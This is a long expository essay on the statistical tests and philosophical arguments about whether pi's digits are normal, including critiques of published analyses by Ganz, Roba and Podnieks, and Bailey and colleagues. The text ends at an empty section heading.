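No one has proved that pi is normal, so the evidence about how its digits behave comes from counting the ones that people have computed. Statisticians compare the counts with a model in which each digit is an independent roll of a fair ten-sided die. Pi's digits are fixed, but the comparison still has an exact meaning because the model makes all 10<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* digits equally probable. A tester picks a quantity, such as the number of 7s, and calculates the p-value, which is the proportion of those strings with a value at least as extreme as pi's. A p-value of 0.01 means that, by this measure, pi's first *n* digits are among the most extreme 1% of strings.

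The tester has to choose the quantity to measure before looking at the digits. Suppose someone counts how many of the first 100 decimals agree with those of pi. Pi scores 100, and a random string would do so with probability 10<sup>−100</sup>, so the test rejects the model of random digits, but we learn nothing about pi. Milder versions of this mistake are common and much harder to spot.

The model also differs from normality. Champernowne's constant is normal, but its early digits contain so many 1s that it would fail any reasonable test for fair digits. The tests cover only a prefix, so any conclusion about the limit needs a further argument.

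### A worked chi-squared test

The usual test of digit counts is Pearson's chi-squared test. For each digit, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the ten results. *Frequency Distributions of π (Pi) from 100 to 3-Billion Decimal Digits* works through the first 100 decimals of pi, where each digit's expected count is 10.

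| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 8 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Difference | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared, divided by 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The bottom row adds up to 4.2. Under the model, the count of each digit among *n* places has a variance of 0.09*n*. Dividing this variance by the expected count, *n*/10, gives an average of 0.9 for each digit, so the total averages 9. About 5% of random strings score above 16.9, and about 5% score below 3.3. A score of 4.2 is on the low side but ordinary, since roughly one random string in ten scores lower. Very low scores are as suspicious as very high ones, because a fair die rarely produces such even counts.

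The same page gives chi-squared values for 55 prefixes, from 100 to 3 billion decimals long, and all lie between 2.8 and 10.8. This is weaker evidence than passing 55 independent tests, because each longer prefix contains all the shorter ones.

### De Morgan and the missing 7s

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan counted how often each digit appears in the value of pi that William Shanks published in 1853. He found only 44 sevens among its 608 figures, including the 3 before the decimal point, when about 61 would be expected. He put the odds at 45 to 1 against a count at least this far from the average in either direction. He joked that the circle-squarers and the interpreters of biblical prophecy should meet and agree on the reason.

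De Morgan's odds are correct for a digit chosen in advance. The standard deviation of the count is 7.4, so 44 sevens is about 2.3 standard deviations below the expected count. But he picked 7 because it was the rarest digit, and the chance that at least one of the ten digits strays this far from it is about 20%. His counts for 0 to 9 were 60, 62, 67, 68, 64, 56, 62, 44, 58 and 67. Their chi-squared is 7.5, which is below the average for random digits.

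According to Gizmodo, the shortage of 7s convinced De Morgan that Shanks had made a mistake, and a 1946 computation showed an error at the 528th decimal. Shanks did go wrong there, but the correct digits, printed in *A New Approximation to π* (Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, 1947), show that his error did not cause the shortage.

| Decimal places | 7s in Shanks's value | 7s in pi | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
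| 1 to 527 | 37 | 37 | 52.7 |
| 528 to 607 | 7 | 13 | 8.0 |
| All 607 | 44 | 50 | 60.7 |

Nearly all of the shortage of sevens is in the digits Shanks got right. His 80 wrong digits contain 7 sevens, about as many as we would expect by chance. The true digits in those places happen to contain 13, which brings the total to within one and a half standard deviations of the average.

Digit counts are a poor check on arithmetic, because a slip in a long sum usually produces wrong digits that look as random as the right ones. Shanks's first slip was leaving out a zero in a term of his series for the arctangent of 1/5. American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014) points out that this term is a repeating decimal with a period of 210 digits, so Shanks probably lost the zero while copying digits he had already worked out. He made at least three more mistakes in the same 80 places.

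### The digits of e in 1949

Reitwiesner recalls in *An ENIAC Determination of π and e* (2004) that in June 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use ENIAC, an early US Army electronic computer, to measure how random the digits of pi and e are. *Statistical Treatment of Values of First 2,000 Decimal Digits* (Metropolis, Reitwiesner and von Neumann, 1950) gives the digit counts, starting with the digit before the decimal point.

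| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 182 | 212 | 207 | 189 | 195 | 205 | 200 | 197 | 202 | 211 | 4.11 |
| e | 196 | 190 | 208 | 202 | 201 | 197 | 204 | 198 | 202 | 202 | 1.11 |

The result for pi is unremarkable, but the counts for e are unusually close to 200. Only about one random string in 1,250 has a chi-squared as low as 1.11. The value had also dropped suddenly from 2.22 at 1,900 digits. Metropolis and colleagues thought that "something number-theoretically significant may be occurring" near the 2,000th digit, and asked for more digits of e.

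The ENIAC team computed 500 more digits of e. At 2,500 digits chi-squared was 1.90, still so low that only 0.7% of random strings score lower, and the three mathematicians concluded that the digits of e had a non-random character. But the first 2,000 of those digits were the ones that had raised the suspicion. The 500 new digits alone have a chi-squared of about 4.9, and about one random string in six scores lower, so they give no real support to the idea that the digits of e are too evenly distributed.

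The original probability of one in 1,250 is also too low. The three mathematicians tested two constants and would have reported counts that were too uneven as well as too even, so they had four chances to find something. That raises the probability to about one in 300. A result that unlikely is still surprising, but people who run many tests occasionally get one.

### Every short block in 22.4 trillion digits

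ENIAC's 2,000 digits were enough to detect only large biases. Under the model, the share of 7s in *n* digits has a standard deviation of 0.3/√*n*, or 0.67 percentage points when *n* is 2,000, so a digit with a true frequency of 10.5% would usually have gone unnoticed.

Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted how often every block of one, two or three digits occurs in the 22.4 trillion decimals from his own record computation and in 18.7 trillion hexadecimal digits. This gave 1,110 frequencies in base 10 and 4,368 in base 16. None differed from its expected value by more than four standard deviations. Among this many frequencies, we would expect about 0.35 such deviations by chance, so finding none is the most likely result.

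Trueb also checked whether the frequencies varied as much as they should, which would have exposed counts that were too even. For three-digit decimal blocks, the variance of the frequencies was 4.18 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, and the model predicts (4.45 ± 0.20) × 10<sup>−17</sup>. This difference of 1.33 standard deviations was the largest of his six discrepancies.

Roba and Podnieks (2025) point out in *Digits of pi* that the variance of the ten single-digit frequencies was about 25% higher than predicted, and ask whether this should count as confirming that the digits are equally frequent. But a variance estimated from only ten frequencies is very imprecise. Under the model, the typical error is 47%, so an excess of 25% is about half a standard deviation. It corresponds to a chi-squared of about 11 in the earlier test, a value that a quarter of random strings exceed.

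The standard deviation of a single digit's frequency in this sample is 0.3/√(22.46 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 6.3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A bias typically has to be about four times as large, 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, to push the frequency more than four standard deviations from 10%. If 7s made up 10.000025% of the digits, there would be about 5.7 million too many of them. With that bias, someone who bought a million tickets for 10 cents each, each paying $1 if the digit at a given place is 7, would make an average total profit of 25 cents. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many digits, so even the 314 trillion digits now available reduce the smallest detectable bias by a factor of less than four.

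### Using pi's digits to estimate pi

In *Can π generate itself?*, published in August 2026, Alessandro Razeto and Nicola Rossi of Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory tested all 314 trillion decimals in a different way, using them as a source of random points in a square with sides of length 1. Seven digits gave a point's horizontal coordinate and the next seven its vertical coordinate, so 0.1415926 and 0.5358979 would make one point. A quarter-circle of radius 1 covers π/4 of the square. If the points are spread evenly, about π/4 of them should fall inside the quarter-circle, so multiplying the observed share by four gives an estimate of pi.

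Of 22.4 trillion points, 17.6 trillion fell inside, giving an estimate of 3.14159313 with a standard error of 0.00000035. The estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above pi, and random digits would miss by at least as much 17% of the time.

The agreement is even better than it appears, because the method biases the estimate upward. Cutting a coordinate off after seven digits lowers it by an average of 0.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, so a few points that belong just outside the arc end up inside. Cutting off both coordinates adds about 10<sup>−7</sup> to the share of points inside, and therefore 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to the estimate. Perfectly random digits would give 3.14159305 on average, and the actual result is about 0.2 standard errors from that.

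However, the estimate depends mostly on four of the 14 digits in each group. For about 98% of points, the first two digits of each coordinate determine whether the point is inside.

Razeto and Rossi ran another check that uses all the digits equally. The record expansion comes in 628 files, and for each file they counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit groups occurred. If the digits were random, each group would occur about 7,100 times per file. A chi-squared test on each file gave 628 p-values, which were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as expected for random digits. Razeto and Rossi present this mainly as a check for errors in their software. It is also a demanding test of the digits, because the blocks are more than twice as long as Trueb's. They stress that none of their results proves normality, and that the digits of a fixed number cannot literally be independent.

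### Ganz's 222 blocks

In 2014 Reinhard Ganz published "The Decimal Expansion of π Is Not Statistically Random". Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) describe and repeat his test, which has several stages, in *Reproducibility in computational science*. The test starts by dividing almost all of the first ten trillion decimals into 222 blocks of five billion groups of nine digits. It then counts the groups in each block that contain the same digit at least five times in a row, such as 157777704.

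In random digits, a run of five or more starts at the first place of a group with probability 1/10,000 and at each of the next four places with probability 0.9/10,000. These probabilities add up to 0.00046, so a block should have about 2.3 million groups with such a run. Ganz gave a block the value 1 if it had more than 2.3 million and 0 otherwise. If the digits are random, the 222 values should behave like tosses of a fair coin.

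He then measured the runs of equal values. The string 00100011, for example, has runs of lengths 2, 1, 3 and 2. For a fair coin, the difference between one run's length and the next should be positive as often as negative, and a similar symmetry should hold for runs further apart. Ganz's two test statistics were 3.933 and 3.496, both above 3.488, a threshold that fair tosses should cross, in either direction, only once in a thousand tests.

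Bailey and colleagues got exactly the same numbers as Ganz. They then tried nine other block sizes, which divided the same digits into between 213 and 258 blocks instead of 222, and none of the results crossed its threshold. If pi had the flaw that Ganz described, it is hard to see why it should appear with 222 blocks and vanish with 217 or 226. They could not rule out that Ganz had picked 222 because it gave a striking result, or had hit on it by luck.

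The choice of 222 blocks has an innocent explanation, because 222 blocks of five billion groups use 9.99 trillion of the ten trillion digits. But *Does Pi Conspire?* (2024) explains that the theory doesn't require five billion groups per block, so the number of blocks was still a free choice. It also notes that Ganz published a rebuttal in 2016.

The reanalysis shows convincingly that the result is not robust, but it does not explain why some of the statistics are so high. With 236 blocks, one statistic reached 3.440 against a threshold of 3.454, and with 231 blocks one reached 2.985. Values this high should be rare, though the tests all use the same digits and so are not independent. Perhaps the statistic does not follow the distribution that Ganz assumed, in which case it would cross the threshold more often than one time in a thousand. Running the same procedure on many strings of simulated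 random digits would show whether it does.

### Why a running total stays on one side

Roba and Podnieks have a broader complaint. They examined the first billion decimals of twelve constants, including pi, e and √2, and the first ten billion in the case of pi. For each constant they kept a running total of the digits. The average of the digits 0 to 9 is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 2.872, so after *n* random digits the total should be near 4.5*n*, with a standard deviation of 2.872√*n*. They calculated

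*d*<sub>*n*</sub> = (total of the first *n* digits − 4.5*n*) / (2.872√*n*)

for every *n* up to a billion, and plotted how often each value occurred.

Roba and Podnieks expected a bell curve centred on zero because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows such a curve. Instead, more than 90% of the values for √2 lay between −1.48 and −0.36. For pi, most of the values up to ten billion digits lay between 0 and 1.6. The totals for seven of the twelve constants stayed almost entirely above or below the expected line. Roba and Podnieks concluded that none of these expansions is truly random data.

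Their calculation applies the central limit theorem to the wrong collection of numbers. For a fixed *n*, the theorem describes how *d*<sub>*n*</sub> varies from one random string to another. It does not describe how *d*<sub>*n*</sub> varies along a single string as *n* grows, because successive values share most of their digits. For *m* smaller than *n*, the correlation between *d*<sub>*m*</sub> and *d*<sub>*n*</sub> is √(*m*/*n*), so it is 0.95 between the values at 900 million and one billion digits. Half of the plotted values come from the second half of the billion digits, and each of these has a correlation of at least 0.71 with the last value. The billion values therefore carry about as much information as a handful of independent ones, which would rarely form a good bell curve.

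A random walk also tends to stay on one side of zero for surprisingly long stretches. The sum of the first *n* digits minus 4.5*n* is a walk in which each digit adds a step between −4.5 and 4.5. After *n* steps, the walk is typically a few times √*n* from zero, and it usually needs on the order of *n* more steps to return. A walk that is above zero after a billion steps may therefore easily stay there for another billion.

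The French mathematician Paul Lévy worked out the exact proportions in 1939. According to his arcsine law, the probability that a long walk spends at most a fraction *x* of its time above zero is

(2/π) arcsin √*x*

Setting *x* to 0.1 gives 20%. By symmetry, another 20% of walks spend at most a tenth of their time below zero, so about 41% of all walks spend at least nine tenths of their time on one side. Only 6% spend between 45% and 55% of their time above zero. Among twelve random walks, we expect about five to spend at least nine tenths of their time on one side and about eight to spend at least three quarters there. The seven constants that Roba and Podnieks describe are about as many as chance would produce.

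A related formula gives the probability that a walk does not return to zero between steps *m* and *n* as (2/π) arcsin √(*m*/*n*). The total for pi stayed above zero from 1.9 billion digits to ten billion. The formula gives this a probability of 29%.

Roba and Podnieks also checked pi's digits against the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, the ratio of *d*<sub>*n*</sub> to √(2 log log *n*) for random digits will, with probability 1, come as close as we like to +1 and −1 infinitely often. For pi, the ratio stayed between 0.24 and 0.60 from 1.9 billion to ten billion digits. But the law concerns the limit, so no finite stretch can contradict it. At ten billion digits the divisor is 2.50, so a ratio of +1 would need a total 2.5 standard deviations above average, and only 0.6% of random strings of that length have a total that high.

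An earlier version of the study shows the risk of inferring a law from one path. In 2014, Podnieks conjectured from the first ten million digits of pi, e and √2 that the result tends to zero. When he and Roba checked more digits, the conjecture failed for most of their constants soon after the ten-millionth digit.

We can test the central limit theorem on a single expansion by cutting the digits into non-overlapping pieces and comparing them. Razeto and Rossi did this for their estimate of pi, and the estimates from the 628 files varied by almost exactly as much as the model predicts.

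### What the tests would miss

Sevcik (2018), in *Fractal analysis of Pi normality*, objects that statistical tests of normality usually cover blocks of fewer than five digits, so they could miss more complicated structure. The seven-digit counts of 2026 reduce this worry but cannot remove it. A 13-digit block should appear on average only once in ten trillion digits, and a particular 20-digit block has only about three chances in a million of appearing anywhere in the 314 trillion known digits. Normality requires the right frequency for blocks of every length, but nearly all of these blocks do not appear in the known digits.

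Sevcik proposed a test that would treat the sequence as a whole. He plotted a billion digits of pi as a jagged line, scaled the line to fit a square and used its length to calculate a fractal dimension, a measure of how thoroughly a curve fills the space around it. The result was 1.888421, and shuffled digits behaved the same way. But with a billion points, the line's length depends almost entirely on the average difference between consecutive digits. If the digits are independent and equally likely, this difference is 3.3, which gives a dimension of 1.8884. The test therefore mostly checks pairs of neighbouring digits, which Trueb tested directly on a much longer expansion.

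Patterns tied to a digit's position could also escape detection. For example, a number could have random digits except for a 7 at every decimal place whose position is a perfect square. The first *n* places contain √*n* squares, about a tenth of which would have been 7s anyway, so there are 0.9√*n* extra 7s. The standard deviation of the count is 0.3√*n*. The excess is therefore about three standard deviations, and would typically be less than four, however many digits we count.

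If the 7s were at the perfect cubes instead, counting digits would not detect the pattern. Trueb's 22.4 trillion places include only about 28,000 cubes, so there would be about 25,000 extra 7s, far less than the standard deviation of 1.4 million. All of the frequency tests would give ordinary results, but a bettor who knew the rule could buy tickets on 7 at those places and win every time.

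## How far the known digits support normality

Normality depends on limiting frequencies, which no finite stretch of digits determines. If we keep the 314 trillion known decimals of pi and put a 0 in every later place, we get a fraction, which is not normal in any base. Continuing with the digits of Champernowne's constant instead gives a number that is normal in base 10. Both numbers begin with the known digits of pi, so those digits alone give no reason to favour one over the other.

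To infer anything about the limit from the known digits, a person needs a prior (their credences before seeing the data) that connects early digits with late ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. If both hypotheses make the known digits equally probable, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds do not change.

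### A Bayes factor for equal frequencies

*Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2016) compares two hypotheses about decimal digits. Both treat the digits as independent draws with fixed probabilities. The hypothesis of equal frequencies is that every digit has probability 1/10. The alternative is that the ten probabilities are unknown and follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to spread credence over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.

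The distribution has a parameter *a*. With *a* = 1 it is flat, so all combinations of digit probabilities are equally credible, and a digit's probability typically differs from 10% by about 9 percentage points. With *a* = 50 the typical difference is 1.3 points. This informed version makes the same predictions as the flat version would after 490 digits in which each digit had occurred 49 times.

Suppose that *N* digits contain *n*<sub>0</sub> 0s, *n*<sub>1</sub> 1s and so on. The Bayes factor in favour of equal frequencies is

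B(*a*, …, *a*) / B(*a* + *n*<sub>0</sub>, …, *a* + *n*<sub>9</sub>) × 10<sup>−*N*</sup>

Here B is the product of the gamma functions of its ten entries, divided by the gamma function of their sum, and the gamma function of a whole number *t* is (*t* − 1)!. For the flat alternative the formula becomes

(*N* + 9)! / (9! × *n*<sub>0</sub>! × *n*<sub>1</sub>! × … × *n*<sub>9</sub>! × 10<sup>*N*</sup>)

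Even the first 100 decimals of pi count heavily against the flat alternative. There are about 4.3 trillion possible sets of ten counts that add up to 100, and the flat alternative makes them all equally probable. If all digits are equally likely, the probability of pi's actual counts is about one in 300 million, which is about 14,300 times their probability under the flat alternative.

After 100 million decimals of pi, the Bayes factor for equal frequencies is 1.86 × 10<sup>30</sup> over the flat alternative and 1.92 × 10<sup>22</sup> over the informed one. After a trillion decimals, the figures are about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The results for e, the square root of 2 and log 2 are similar after 100 million decimals. To check that their method can detect a bias, Gronau and Wagenmakers simulated 1,000 sequences of a million digits in which one digit had probability 11%.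 The Bayes factor was overwhelmingly against equal frequencies in all of them.

For large *N*, the factor against the flat alternative is about 0.00007 × *N*<sup>4.5</sup> × e<sup>−χ²/2</sup>, where χ² is the chi-squared value of the counts. Chi-squared averages 9 for random digits, however many there are, so having ten times as many digits typically multiplies the factor by about 32,000. The enormous figures therefore come in large part from the number of digits and from how widely the alternative spreads its predictions.

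### Where a significance test disagrees

In the first 2,000 digits of e, the digit counts looked suspiciously even to von Neumann's team, but they later become rather uneven. For prefixes between 82,100 and 254,000 digits long, a chi-squared test at the 5% level rejects equal frequencies, while both of Gronau and Wagenmakers's Bayes factors strongly support them. This conflict is known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It also occurs for √2 at some lengths between one and two million digits and between 20 and 40 million.

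At 100,000 digits, a chi-squared of 16.9 is just enough to reject equal frequencies. The digits' shares then typically differ from 10% by about 0.13 percentage points, compared with about 0.09 by chance. Typical differences would be ten times as large as those observed under the informed alternative, and far larger under the flat one. Both alternatives therefore fit the counts much worse than equal frequencies do, although equal frequencies fit rather badly. The Bayes factor in favor of equal frequencies is still about 5 million against the informed alternative and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> against the flat one.

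With a narrower alternative, a Dirichlet distribution with *a* = 10,000, the typical differences are about 0.09 percentage points, and the same counts would favour unequal frequencies by about 3 to 1. That is weak evidence, especially since testing every length up to 100 million gives many chances to find an uneven stretch. The Bayes factors correctly indicate that e shows no large bias, but their size depends on an alternative that hardly anyone would have believed after seeing a few thousand digits.

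Some alternatives are too close to equal frequencies to test. If 7 had a probability of 10.000001% and the other digits shared the rest equally, 100 million digits would give a Bayes factor within about 0.1% of 1.

The method also ignores the order of the digits. In the first 100 million decimals of the repeating decimal 0.01234567890123456789…, each digit appears equally often, so they would give a Bayes factor of about 7 × 10<sup>31</sup> against the flat alternative, nearly forty times pi's. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that they test only single digits, and that even trillions of digits may be too few to test long blocks.

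Both hypotheses assume that the digit probabilities never change, and this assumption matters most for normality. Consider the hypothesis that all digits are equally frequent up to the quadrillionth place and that 7 never occurs after it. It gives the known digits exactly the same probability as permanent equality does, so the Bayes factor between the two is 1. The calculation excludes large, constant biases, but it leaves a late change exactly as credible, relative to permanent equality, as it was before.

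### A credibility of 4.3 × 10<sup>−3064</sup>

Gronau and Wagenmakers knew of only one earlier attempt to measure the support for normality. In 2012, Bailey and colleagues tested the first 15.9 trillion bits of pi and concluded that "π is not normal" had a credibility of 4.3 × 10<sup>−3064</sup>.

They first defined normality for finite strings. A string of *n* bits passes if every block of *m* bits occurs with a frequency within √(log<sub>2</sub> *n* / *n*) of 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, for each *m* up to log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *n*. For 15.9 trillion bits this covers blocks of up to five bits, and pi passed. The test is lenient, because it allows the number of 1s to differ from half the total by 26 million, or 13 standard deviations. Pi's count differed by only 1.1 million.

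The tiny credibility comes from a separate calculation about the gaps between 1s. Let *T* be the distance from one 1 to the next. Then *T* is greater than *d* when at least *d* 0s come between them, which has probability 2<sup>−*d*</sup> for a fair coin. Bailey and colleagues used a Poisson process, which models events that can happen at any moment. Its waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that *T* is greater than *d* is e<sup>−*d*/2</sup>.

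Both distributions have an average wait of 2, but long gaps are far more common under the exponential. Each additional 0 multiplies the probability of a gap by 0.5 for a coin and by 0.61 for the exponential.

| 0s in the gap | Fair coin | Exponential with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.6 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 148 |
| At least 27 | 1 in 134 million | 1 in 729,000 |
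| At least 42 | 1 in 4.4 trillion | 1 in 1.3 billion |

Bailey and colleagues took 42 as the longest gap length for which they had found an example. They then calculated the probability that *K* gaps in a row are no longer than 42 and that the next one is longer:

(1 − e<sup>−21</sup>)<sup>*K*</sup> × e<sup>−21</sup>, with *K* = 9,274,770,297,096

Under the exponential distribution, we expect about 7,000 longer gaps among that many, so the probability of finding none is about e<sup>−7,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−3054</sup>. Multiplying by the final factor, e<sup>−21</sup>, gives 4.3 × 10<sup>−3064</sup>. If we replace e<sup>−21</sup> with the coin's 2<sup>−42</sup>, we expect about two longer gaps, and the probability of finding none is 0.12. The final factor is then 2.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, the probability that one particular gap is so long. The original result is therefore so small almost entirely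 because it was calculated with the wrong distribution.

The same thing happens in their smaller example, which uses 400 million bits. They obtained a probability of 2.6 × 10<sup>−66</sup>, but if the bits were fair coin flips, the chance of finding no gap longer than the longest observed would be 0.47. The evidence seems to grow very quickly with the number of bits only because the exponential distribution fits worse as the gaps get longer.

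Bailey and colleagues also interpreted the probability backwards. They derived it by assuming that pi is normal, so a tiny value would, if anything, count against normality, but they read it as the credibility of the hypothesis that pi is not normal. In the long run, a number that is normal in base 2 must have gaps of each length as often as a fair coin would, not as often as the exponential distribution predicts. But normality does not restrict the gaps in any finite prefix.

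The values of *K* have a problem of their own. Bailey and colleagues define *K* so that the first gap longer than *d* comes immediately after *K* shorter ones. A gap longer than 2 is also longer than 1, so *K* should never fall as *d* rises. But for *d* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 they list 9, 1, 14 and 3. The binary digits of pi after the point explain these values:

0010 0100 0011 1111 0110 1010 1000 1…

The first 1 follows two 0s, the third follows four, the ninth follows one and the fourteenth follows three. The listed *K* is therefore the position of the first gap with exactly *d* 0s in the sequence. Even on this reading, the *K* in the main calculation, listed for *d* = 41, cannot be right, because it is larger than the number of 1s in the prefix, 7.96 trillion.

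A fair coin would produce, on average, about 1.8 gaps of at least 42 zeros in a prefix of this length, and Bailey and colleagues list one of exactly 42. The exponential distribution predicts about 6,000 such gaps. The gaps therefore look just like those of coin tosses, which is the same ordinary kind of evidence that frequency tests provide. The calculation appeared in the journal *Experimental Mathematics* and does not seem to have drawn published criticism.

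### Borel's theorem as a prior

Another approach starts from Borel's theorem that almost every number is normal. Someone who knows only that pi lies between 3 and 4 might spread their credence evenly over that interval, so that each stretch gets a credence equal to its length. The non-normal numbers have total length zero, so this person is certain that pi is normal before seeing any digits after the decimal point.

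However, the numbers whose digits a computer program can print also have total length zero. The same prior therefore makes the person certain that no program can print the digits of pi, which is false. When they learn that such programs exist, they have to update on an event they gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such events. Borel's theorem doesn't help either, because it doesn't establish what proportion of the numbers that programs can print are normal.

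A person therefore needs a narrower group of numbers to compare pi with, and what they expect of pi depends on the group they choose. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Gowers (2023) imagines a child who has met only fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7. Their decimal expansions all end or repeat, so the child may reasonably expect pi's to do so too. With more experience, the child learns that irrational numbers which arise naturally tend to have very irregular digits, and comes to expect the same of pi.

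The evidence about this narrower group is encouraging but limited. Roba and Podnieks report that in 2022 Simon Plouffe searched for patterns in a trillion decimals of pi and a billion decimals of each of ten other constants. He found none, and wrote that no natural constant exhibits a pattern in any base. But no constant in the group, including pi, e and √2, has been proved normal or shown not to be. A bias that began very late in any of these constants would also have gone unnoticed.

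### Why a late bias would need a reason

Gowers thinks mathematicians are extremely confident that pi is normal, more confident than they were about the Riemann hypothesis. He gave that hypothesis, which was still unproved, a probability of at least 90%. He argues that if pi is not normal, there must be a reason for the bias, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows clearly within the first million digits.

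The first step relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, e<sup>π√163</sup> is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

It would be astonishing if a number built from e, pi and a square root came this close to a whole number by accident, and it does not. Number theory gives a series for it that begins 640,320<sup>3</sup> + 744, and the remaining terms are tiny. (The Chudnovsky brothers' series for pi uses the same 640,320.)

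The example also shows a weakness in the second step. Someone who saw only the first twelve decimals, all 9s, would naturally but wrongly conclude that the number was whole. Gowers answers that this pattern lasts a long time and then ends, whereas a bias in pi would have to start after trillions of digits without one. He finds it very hard to imagine a proof that a bias begins so late. Decimal digits depend on the number 10, which seems to have nothing to do with pi, and nobody knows an argument of this kind for any natural irrational constant.

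On this account, "pi is almost certainly normal" means that explanations for a bias of the required kind are rare and that pi probably does not have one. The known digits support this because most conceivable explanations would have produced visible effects by now. Hypothesis A, a conjecture that implies pi is normal in base 2, adds some support that does not come from counting digits.

Gowers's account also explains why the known digits do not support the hypothesis that 7s vanish after the quadrillionth place, although they fit it perfectly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with "grue", his word for things that are green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. The hypothesis about 7s is false if the digits just continue as before, which would be unremarkable, whereas the hypothesis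 of equal frequencies is false only if there is some bias in the digits, which would need a reason.

The argument depends on distinguishing remarkable events from unremarkable ones. Gowers counts an event as remarkable if it was very improbable beforehand and has a very simple description. Six 0s in a row at a chosen place in pi would be remarkable, but 626433 is not, although each has a probability of one in a million. He admits that he has no definition of a simple description that would satisfy Goodman, so a critic can still ask why "equally frequent forever" is simpler than its rivals, and Gowers can answer only by appealing to mathematicians' experience.

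### Are early digits a biased sample?

Philosophers disagree about whether checking cases can support any claim about all whole numbers. Baker (2007) argued in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* that it cannot, because the sample is always biased. People can check only numbers small enough to write down, and a number's size affects its properties.

Some regularities in arithmetic first fail at very large numbers. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every *n*, at least half the numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. He had checked this up to 1,500, but it first fails at 906,150,257. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, cites a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, which is too high in every case anyone has checked. J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that it is sometimes too low, and the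 first such case is below about 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. In both examples a pattern ends, so neither is an example of the late-starting bias that Gowers finds hard to imagine.

Baker withdrew his argument in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024). He still thinks small numbers are a biased sample, but he now believes the bias makes the evidence stronger. Small numbers include most of the special cases that tend to break a general claim. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number is the sum of two primes has to exclude 2. A claim that holds for every number up to 1,000 has therefore passed a severe test.

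This defence does not apply to the digits of pi. The second decimal place is not a special case for normality in the way that 2 is for Goldbach's conjecture, so early digits do not seem to be a harder test than late ones. Gowers's reply to the 2007 argument is a better defence here. He thinks a sample's small size matters only if there is reason to suspect that small cases are unrepresentative, and he sees no such reason for pi's digits.

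Normality also differs from Goldbach's conjecture in that no finite set of digits could refute it, whereas a single even number could refute Goldbach's. One failure would, however, refute the stronger claim that every prefix of pi passes the prefix test of Bailey and colleagues. That claim implies that pi is normal, though pi might still be normal if a prefix failed. The evidence is weaker than the number of prefixes suggests, because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their bits. If we double the length each time, there are only about 44 prefixes up to 16 trillion bits.

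Digit extraction offers only a weak check on whether the early digits of pi are representative. It can compute hexadecimal digits much further out, but each computation yields only a handful, far too few to detect a small bias. Normality also depends on digit frequencies in the limit, and infinitely many digits remain after even the most distant sample.

### How much the prior decides

We can put numbers on this dependence with a simple model. Suppose a person starts with a credence of one half that pi is normal. They divide the other half by where a bias would first become visible, putting half of it on the first 10 digits, a quarter on digits 11 to 100, an eighth on digits 101 to 1,000, and so on. If no bias is visible in the first 100 trillion digits, their credence that pi is not normal falls to one in 16,385.

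Another person also starts at one half but thinks biases are more likely to appear late. This person's shares for the same stretches are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which also add up to 1. After the same 100 trillion digits, this person's credence that pi is not normal is still one in 16. A quadrillion digits would reduce it only to one in 17.

Paseau proves that if every new case adds some support and the total support cannot exceed 1, then some initial stretch of cases provides almost all the support that finite evidence can ever give. The proof doesn't show how long that stretch is. Gowers's argument in effect gives a reason to expect it to be short for pi, because he thinks a bias would probably have appeared within a million digits. Someone whose only doubt about normality was that a bias might begin after the googolth digit would learn nothing about normality from the digits we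 have, and no calculation from those digits could show that they were wrong.

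## Unpredictability relative to a computing budget

A proof that pi is normal would not by itself justify charging 10 cents for a ticket on its googolth digit. Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112…, is known to be normal in base 10, yet anyone with pencil and paper can work out its googolth digit. Someone who knows how the number is constructed should pay up to $1 for the right ticket and nothing for the other nine.

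### The googolth digit of Champernowne's constant

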